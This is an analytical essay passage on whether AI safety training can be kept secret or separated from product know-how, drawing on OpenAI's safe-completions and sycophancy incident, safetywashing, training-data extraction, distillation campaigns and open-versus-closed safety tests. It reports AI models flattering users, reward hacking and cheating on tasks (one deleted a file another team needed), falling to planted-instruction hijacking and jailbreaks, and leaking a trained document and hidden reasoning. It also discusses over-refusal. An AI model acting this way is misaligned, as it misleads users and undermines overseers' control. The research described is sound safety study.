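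They had little evidence on how much of this was due to RLHF. OpenAI had released one model trained on example responses and a later one trained with RL. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but OpenAI might have changed other things too. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an "economically unviable" product that seemed to lack RLHF. The critic was guessing about how Sydney was trained. Because companies kept their recipes secret, it was hard to say what safety training was worth.

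In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes most technical alignment work as "market-supplied safety", which companies fund because it makes their models acceptable to customers, governments and the press. Nielsen thinks this work also speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities. If companies do fund alignment work to make their models acceptable, they will probably treat some of the results as commercial secrets.

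### One reward for safety and helpfulness

OpenAI's safe-completions method, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, ties the two together in the reward itself, $r = h \cdot s$, where $s$ and $h$ are the scores from the safety and helpfulness reward models described earlier. The benefit of a small improvement in either score is then

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s} = h, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial h} = s.$$

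Raising the safety score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.08 to the reward of a response with a helpfulness score of 0.8, but only 0.02 if the helpfulness score is 0.2. How strongly training favours safety therefore depends on the helpfulness model. A group that received only the safety model could not reproduce the method, and if it trained on the safety score alone, its model could earn the maximum score by refusing everything.

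The helpfulness model also has to score refusals. Yuan and colleagues count a response as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods.

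OpenAI also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity from the two models in its controlled comparison, which differed only in their safety training. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. They did the same for two commercial models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
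| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Commercial pair: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| Commercial pair: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is good evidence that safety training affects what customers get. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, safe-completion training matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. But on malicious requests about illegal activity, the model trained with safe-completions was slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious.

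OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than the human judgments. The grader gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition and a refusal with advice or alternatives a higher one, so a method that trains the model to add advice or alternatives is bound to score well. All the test prompts also concerned safety, so the results do not suggest that a competitor who copied the method would get a model that writes better code.

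The experiment also shows that safety training can be replaced separately, since OpenAI exchanged one method for another and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. OpenAI could publish its safety training data without its coding data, and a competitor's model would then give better answers to borderline questions.

OpenAI published the formula and the short prompts it used to grade intent, helpfulness and severity of harm in its tests. It did not publish the two reward models, the full policies or the training data. Another developer could build rough versions of the reward models from the published material, but would have to work out for itself where a permissible overview of car theft turns into instructions.

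### When users liked the less safe model

Safety and customer satisfaction can also conflict. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI's RL stage combines reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules and popular with users. One ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

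Suppose a user describes a plan to quit a job and stake their savings on a weak business idea. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w.$$

At $w = 0.2$ the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.66, but at $w = 0.4$ the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking switches at $w = 1/3$. Neither signal has changed, and each might still be useful on its own.

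OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and later said launching it had been the wrong decision.

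In a case like this, the safety recipe can't be separated from the product recipe, because the weight given to users' ratings in training affects both how much people enjoy ChatGPT and whether it encourages someone in a crisis. Publishing these reward weights would show competitors how OpenAI balances the two, but they would be of limited use to most competitors because few have comparable ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

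OpenAI could share what it had learned much more easily than its training recipe. It explained which kind of signal had caused the trouble and which test it had lacked, without publishing model weights or user ratings. Other developers could immediately check their own models for the same fault.

### Safety that customers pay for

Most research counts reducing over-refusal as a safety improvement, and it also improves the product. Customers notice over-refusal immediately. A nurse who asks what dose is lethal in order to avoid it, and gets a lecture instead of an answer, may try another company's model.

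Training a model to be safe without refusing too often takes more than safety data. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) found that open reasoning models often use their reasoning as a "rubber stamp" for refusals. Kim and Kumar trained a small model to explore harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning but still give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded both harmful reasoning, up to a limit, and a safe final answer. When they applied the combined reward to the whole response, the model's reasoning became more harmful even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately worked better, and the finished model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its type and size.

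For the harmless prompts, Kim and Kumar took their helpfulness reward from the public Skywork reward model and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Their safety scores came from OpenAI's moderation service. So even an academic project on needless refusals used a general measure of answer quality, of the kind companies also use to improve their products. But the project is public, so a competitor who wants fewer needless refusals can start from it without OpenAI's help.

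Customers also pay for agents that don't cheat. If a coding agent tampers with a test, the customer may not find out for weeks that the program is broken. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on why laboratories withhold safety work, gives methods that reliably reduce reward hacking as an example of something a company might be reluctant to share. These methods are probably the best evidence for the claim that safety research helps rivals. But the experiments with Hacker-Opus showed that reward hacking can also lead to much more dangerous behaviour, so sharing the methods would also do a lot of good.

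Safety training becomes more commercially valuable if a company cannot release a model until it is safer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports on employees who think their companies' strongest models may be too dangerous to release. A method that made such a model safe enough to sell could be worth as much as the model itself. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety will become critical to usefulness as models act more independently, but warns that markets take time to adjust and that safety research also takes time.

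Customers do not pay for every kind of safety, however. A commenter on the closed-door post points out that a business has good reason to avoid a model that embarrasses it, but little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, because it bears only a tiny share of that risk. Training a model to refuse questions about biological weapons mostly protects people who are not the company's customers, so a developer would lose few sales by sharing the recipe. The security risks described earlier still apply, though, and a developer that is widely trusted on this subject may also value its reputation.

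### What safety scores measure

Removing the safety data from Tulu 3's training cut its safety score sharply and left most other skills roughly unchanged, which suggests that at least refusal training can be separated from product quality. Many safety tests measure something broader than refusals, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scores on such tests simply rise as models get more capable.

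They took the results of 26 assistant models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. If $B$ is the table of results, with one row per model and one column per test, and $v$ is the combination of tests along which the models differ most, the capability score of model $i$ is

$$c_i = (Bv)_i.$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They scored every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model.

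| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
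| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety tests they examined largely measure general capability. For example, a larger model trained on more text tends to do better on TruthfulQA even if nobody has worked on its honesty. They call it safetywashing when a developer presents an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

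The way a test is scored can decide the matter. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. In the simple case of a right or wrong answer, with $C$ as the stated confidence and $p_C$ as the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_C - C)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_C(1-p_C)\big],$$

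and lower is better. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. A model that states 80% and is right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, but scores 0.10 because it is more accurate. The correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for a measure based on the first part alone.

These results suggest that publishing some safety techniques would help a developer's competitors more than publishing others. A technique that raises TruthfulQA scores by making the model more accurate would help a competitor as much as any other gain in accuracy, even if it is called safety research. But more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, so developers have to work on that separately, and a technique that only improves this resistance would not give a competitor a more capable model.

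The correlations for jailbreaks are fairly weak evidence on their own. With 26 models, a correlation beyond 30% in either direction would appear about one time in seven even if the true correlation were zero. Ren and colleagues also compared finished models from different developers, which does not show the effect of one developer adding or removing safety training. Tulu 3's ablation measures that effect directly, and its result is consistent with theirs. But the models in both studies are old, and neither study tested agents, whose safety training is probably harder to separate from their other skills.

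### Why laboratories keep safety work private

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for holding back important safety research for commercial gain. A company might want to be the only one that corporate customers trust, or to be ready first if regulation tightens. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it.

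Accounts from staff are mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said most of OpenAI's research on existential risk is published, but that colleagues might have a harder time than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

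A prominent Anthropic employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if it hurt the business, though it did not publish everything. Another researcher said more recently that staff are generally free to publish but weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

The post gives several ordinary explanations for unpublished work and says they probably account for most of it. Writing a good paper takes time that a busy team could spend on the next model. A series of small engineering fixes may make a product much safer without containing an idea that seems new enough to publish. The post describes itself as speculative in places, and expresses confidence only that laboratories keep some safety research private, not in any explanation of why. It relies on a handful of conversations and public comments, and suggests counting safety publications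 over time to test the idea properly.

The self-driving car industry is a better-documented comparison. The post describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. They also worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how it builds its models. Only the second concern is exposure in the sense used here, because the first would apply even if the data revealed nothing beyond safety knowledge.

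Google DeepMind's publication rules are the clearest reported case of commercial secrecy at an AI laboratory. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former scientists in an April 2025 report that the company had made it harder to publish research. An extract on Slashdot mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

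These rules cover AI research in general, so they do not show that DeepMind treats safety work the same way. But some of the papers reportedly held back bear on safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says they included work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Neither kind of paper would have to reveal how Google builds its products. A six-month embargo also suggests a concern with timing, because it gives the company a head start in using a safety method without making that method any easier to separate from a product.

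The table applies the distinction to some of the examples above. The last column is a judgment about incentives, since the companies have not explained most of these decisions.

| Material | What else publication would reveal or require | Whether secrecy would pay anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model for safe-completions | A general measure of answer quality, built for the product | Yes |
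| Weights on OpenAI's reward signals | How the company balances popularity against other aims | Yes |
| A method that stops agents from cheating | Possibly the training tasks | Yes, customers want it |
| Harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses | Little, if staff wrote them | Slightly |
| A paper on a model's unsafe behaviour | Little, if it omits working attacks | Yes, to avoid bad publicity |

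Companies gain something from secrecy in every row of the table, so a company's refusal to publish is poor evidence that the material is inseparable from its product. A better test is whether the company could remove the revealing part and still have something useful to release. OpenAI did this when it published the rules from Rule-Based Rewards and kept the reward model private. It could not do the same with the helpfulness model for safe-completions, but it could release a few thousand borderline prompts written by its staff, with answers its policy allows. These would reveal little beyond which answers OpenAI permits on subjects such as car theft.

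## What a deployed model reveals about its own training

Keeping a recipe secret protects only what people cannot learn from the finished model. For example, anyone can find out roughly which answers OpenAI allows about car theft by asking ChatGPT. Researchers have recovered training examples from open-weight models, and one user recovered much of a policy document from a closed model. Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese companies have also trained models on huge numbers of Claude's answers.

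### Recovering examples from open models

Chat software marks the start of each turn in a conversation with special tokens that users normally don't see. Developers introduce these tokens in post-training, so they appear mainly in post-training examples. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used this fact by giving a model only the token that opens a user's turn, with no message. The model then wrote a user's question and an answer, which is what usually followed that token in training.

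Xu and colleagues used a similar method in 2024 to generate new training data, and suspected that the model had memorized some of it. Checking this requires a model whose post-training data is public, so Barbero and colleagues chose OLMo 2. They generated a million examples with the 13B version and searched the model's 939,344 SFT examples for the closest match to each.

The usual way to compare two texts $a$ and $b$ is to count the single-character edits $d(a,b)$ that turn one into the other:

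$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts. In a test on 100,000 outputs, a negligible share scored above 0.9, a threshold Google had used to measure memorization in Gemini 2.5. But this measure penalizes trivial differences. One output asked for the value of $y$ in $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432 = y$, exactly as a training example did, but offered different multiple-choice options. It scored only 0.70.

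Barbero and colleagues therefore compared the texts' meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers $e$, scaled to length 1, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The product $e(a)\cdot e(b)$ is close to 1 for a good match, and the two versions of the $y$ question scored 0.986. Using a threshold of 0.95, which they chose after reading samples, they estimate that counting edits understates the amount of recoverable data by at least a factor of ten. The model being tested was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier training or that appeared in many versions.

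A high score does not prove that the model memorized a particular example. In one match at the threshold, the model's problem described a girl who was 54 inches tall and had a brother, while the girl in the training example was 55 inches tall and had a sister. A model that had learned this type of problem could write a new one without having memorized the original. Starting from the marker instead of the token that opens any document also raised the average score only from 0.857 to 0.892.

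A near copy of an arithmetic problem is as useful to a competitor as the original. Near copies of safety data are less useful because a few words can determine whether a request is harmful, and a jailbreak may stop working if its wording changes.

### Training on the recovered data

To test whether the recovered data was useful, the researchers filtered it with Google's Gemini 2.5 and used about 930,000 examples to train the 7B version of OLMo 2. The table compares the result with their own rerun of Ai2's original SFT.

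| Training data | Reasoning (BBH) | Knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 61.2 | 73.8 | 20.8 | 66.2 |
| Recovered | 51.6 | 60.5 | 78.5 | 17.1 | 50.3 |

The recovered data worked about as well as the original on several tests, but the instruction-following score fell by 16 points. Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few of the examples covered that skill. The model trained on the recovered data also belonged to the same family as the model it came from, so a competitor with a different base model might benefit less from the data.

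The model reproduced users' prompts as well as answers, which is odd because SFT usually trains a model only on the answers. The researchers offer a tentative explanation, based on the same kind of gradient product that SafeTulu used. Learning the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta \log P(A\mid Q)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(Q).$$

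This is positive when the changes that help a model answer a question also make it more likely to write that question. For instance, training on polynomial division could make the model more likely to produce polynomials in general.

The researchers also extracted RL training data, even though RL rewards good answers and does not train a model to repeat prompts. They recovered some questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7B model trained with RL on public mathematics problems. RL had raised the probability of some training questions from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, so such a question should appear about once in 100,000 attempts, the number the researchers made, instead of once in 100 billion. In a separate test, they trained a model with RL, extracted 57,000 problems from it and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The copy did about as well as the first model on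 four mathematics benchmarks.

None of these benchmarks measured refusals. Safety examples make up about 12% of OLMo 2's SFT data, so the method probably recovered some of them, but whether a model trained on them would refuse the right requests is unknown. The method recovers only prompts and responses, not the reward model, the rubric or the settings.

If a developer releases a model's weights but withholds its safety data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, outsiders can probably still recover some of that data. They would struggle to tell real examples from invented ones, because they have no dataset to check against. If the data includes users' conversations, this uncertainty does little to protect those users, since even an unconfirmed copy could expose someone.

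Closed models are harder to attack this way because the company's software adds the markers, so a user would have to imitate them convincingly in an ordinary message. Barbero and colleagues think this may be possible but did not try it.

### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

People can also recover training text from a closed model through ordinary conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt and noticed references to a section called "soul_overview". He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account of regenerating the response ten times and finding only one difference, a missing parenthetical.

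A model making the text up would probably have written something different each time. Weiss also thought the text was "too lossy to be runtime injection", meaning it had too many small errors for Claude to be copying it from a hidden prompt (quoted in WinBuzzer, *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character*, 2025).

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She said the extracted versions were not always accurate but were mostly faithful, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 ‘Soul’ Text Came From Internal Training Guide*.

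In January 2026 Anthropic published its full constitution, more than 35,000 tokens long, and gave up nearly all copyright control over it (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The leak may have sped up publication, but Askell had already said a fuller version was coming.

This is strong evidence that a written policy may not stay secret if a developer trains a model on its text. The same risk probably applies to deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall policies in its reasoning. But a single document that shapes a model's whole character is unusually easy to recover, because the model may be trained on it many times. One refusal among hundreds of thousands of examples is much harder to recover. Weiss also did not recover how Anthropic turned the document into prompts, labels or rewards, and the published full version did not reveal this either.

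### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy the finished model's behaviour without its training data, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Barbero and colleagues point out that it passes on some of the original data whenever the first model repeats that data in its answers.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, mostly on coding, tool use and other agent skills.

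DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, but two of its reported uses are the closest to safety training. It had Claude grade responses against rubrics, using it as a reward model for RL. Anthropic has not released a reward model for Claude, but anyone with access to Claude can ask it to judge answers, much as Ai2 did with GPT-4o. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer users away from these subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to write training examples for a policy that Anthropic had not chosen. The same technique would work for a policy on weapons or self-harm.

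The reported volumes then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The following figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
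| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning on coding and agent tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering its own customers with Claude and saving some exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The same, for selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning up extracted reasoning and judging outputs |
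| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Rewriting users' sessions as training data and judging answers |

Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning to make copying harder, and returns a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

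Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, because the evidence is largely Anthropic's own records of its traffic. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and would benefit from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors. In some of the February cases, though, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

### The US advisory and China's reply

The White House had accused mostly China-based groups of similar campaigns in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their AI development, "not merely a supplement".

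The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped. The advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5's release would still fall after the stated copying period.

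One proposal is for American companies to subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. This could make the stolen data less useful, but it could also mislead safety researchers, who could be mistaken for distillers because they often send thousands of similar prompts in their tests.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. The ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

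The Commerce Ministry is right that American developers train on Chinese models' outputs. Ai2 used DeepSeek R1 to write the safety responses for Olmo 3. But R1's licence allows this, while Anthropic's terms do not, and Ai2 did not need false accounts. The ministry also objects to the terms themselves, saying some American companies abuse their market position by imposing broad geographic restrictions.

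### How much the volumes matter

Lambert, the first author of the Tulu 3 paper, doubted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in February that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. He called the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's SFT data had about 20 billion tokens.

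Another part of the argument, besides volume, was that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons researchers can't easily predict. Large-scale RL also requires a model to learn from its own responses, so a company cannot substitute Claude's responses at that stage.

The September figures weaken the argument about volume. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times Olmo 3's SFT data. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 80 times the total Lambert had dismissed. The technical objections still hold, but a company can use Claude to write RL tasks and grade the results even if its own model has to produce the responses. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure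 the benefit, and that much depends on how well a company can fit the data into its own training.

Training a model for safety takes far less data than training it for general ability. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on about 110,000 examples, and Tulu 3's safety data is about the same size. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would therefore have been more than enough to copy many of Claude's refusals. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies list refusals of dangerous requests among the things the companies sought.

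### Whether safety behaviour copies over

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to models distilled from it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that people may copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. This is plausible when they collect only coding and reasoning transcripts, since these contain few refusals. Classifiers that guard a chatbot cannot carry over either, because they are separate from the model that writes the answers.

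But a company that wants the refusals can copy many of them. Ai2 did so when it trained Tulu 3 partly on GPT-4o's responses to harmful prompts. "Do not transfer" therefore describes what happens when the copier leaves safety out. Anthropic gives no figures for how distilled models respond to harmful requests, but it does report that distillation can increase dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If safety behaviour spreads less easily, publishing a good set of safety examples could help reduce the risk Anthropic describes.

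### What secrecy still protects

Keeping ordinary refusal behaviour secret therefore seems fairly futile. Anyone can ask a closed model thousands of borderline questions and record which ones it refuses, although the company may suspend their account. Publishing the same examples would save others some time and money, but would reveal little about the model's behaviour that they couldn't find out themselves. A written policy that a company has trained into its model is also unlikely to stay secret in the long term.

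Secrecy protects the rest of the recipe much better. Barbero and colleagues needed a model's weights, many outputs and another strong model to filter them, and still lost much of the instruction-following ability. A model's answers don't reveal which experiments failed, how its developer weighted the rewards, or which environments were used to train an agent not to cheat. A complete recipe would let a competitor skip much of the trial and error, which took up most of Ai2's computing time for Olmo 3.

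Even the companies that used thousands of false accounts mainly wanted reasoning, coding and agent skills. A developer that published its refusal data would therefore give them little they wanted, though a method for training reliable agents would be useful to them.

Some safety measures also protect a company's commercial secrets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. Publishing the training data for Fable's cyber safeguards might help competitors copy the skills those safeguards protect and help hackers misuse them.

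## Whether the safety gap between open and closed models shows undisclosed know-how

Some people argue that closed models behave more safely than open ones, so their developers must have valuable know-how they have not published. That follows only if models with secret recipes are safer than models with public ones, and if know-how explains the gap better than filters, money or different priorities do.

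### Which models the tests compare

The ideal test would compare closed models with fully open ones such as Olmo 3. Most recent tests instead use open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which also keep most of their safety data private. A gap between those models and Claude could mean that one secret recipe works better than another, but it isn't evidence of how well public recipes work.

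The few results for fully open models are mixed. In the first AILuminate safety grades, published by the industry group MLCommons in December 2024, Anthropic's Claude got "very good", as did small open-weight models from Google and Microsoft. GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama got "good", and Ai2's OLMo was the only model graded "poor". Olmo 3 looks much better. In SORRY-Bench tests by Latif and colleagues, its finished 7B versions gave unsafe answers less than half as often as Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with an unpublished recipe.

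Larger gaps appear between American models and Chinese open-weight ones. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on leading American models.

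The gap was less uniform a year later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June.

| Test | Design | What counts as unsafe | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose, alone and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | A fully compliant answer | Complied with few, even with a jailbreak |
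| Sensitive biology | Private questions, with and without public jailbreaks | A fully compliant answer, whether or not it is accurate | Complied more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks that require turning a software flaw into an attack, with up to 300 turns each | Working on without a refusal or block | Never refused |
| Agent hijacking | Instructions planted in emails, calendar events and documents | Carrying out the attacker's task | Resisted all 31 public attacks; held out against an automated attacker longer than other open-weight models, but less long than American ones |

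The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same weakness in Moonshot's newer model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network.

### Closed models that cheat more than open ones

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, also tests whether agents cheat. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. An agent fails if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

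| Models | Weights | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Closed | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, but two closed models cheated more than any open-weight model. The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably separate it from GPT-6.2 Astra, and the difference between Claude Opus 5 and the best open-weight model means little. But the lead of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic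 models over the open-weight group is too large to be chance.

If unpublished know-how explains that lead, two companies have it, not closed developers in general. The rankings also change with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting planted instructions, despite their middling results on cheating.

### Filters around the model

A closed model usually comes with filters like Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed developers combine these filters with safety training and enforcement of their usage policies. Anyone who downloads a model can switch its filters off.

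CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their filters on, as the public would use them. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no filters, as someone who downloaded them would. This fairly measures the risk each model poses, but it is a poor way to compare safety training because only the American models had the added protection of filters.

A tester could isolate the effect of filters by running the same closed model with and without them. Anthropic did this for its classifiers, which cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. That drop of at least 81 points is nearly as large as the 86-point gap between DeepSeek and the American models in 2025. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison shows only that filters can produce a gap of about this size.

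CAISI's results on exploit development offer more direct evidence. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with the filters off but the trained refusals intact. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in attacking the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38.1% of the possible milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models' training may have made them refuse some tasks, but it did not stop them from building attacks, so any protection they offer against this kind of misuse must come largely from the filters. CAISI could measure how much the filters contribute by rerunning its refusal tests on these unfiltered versions.

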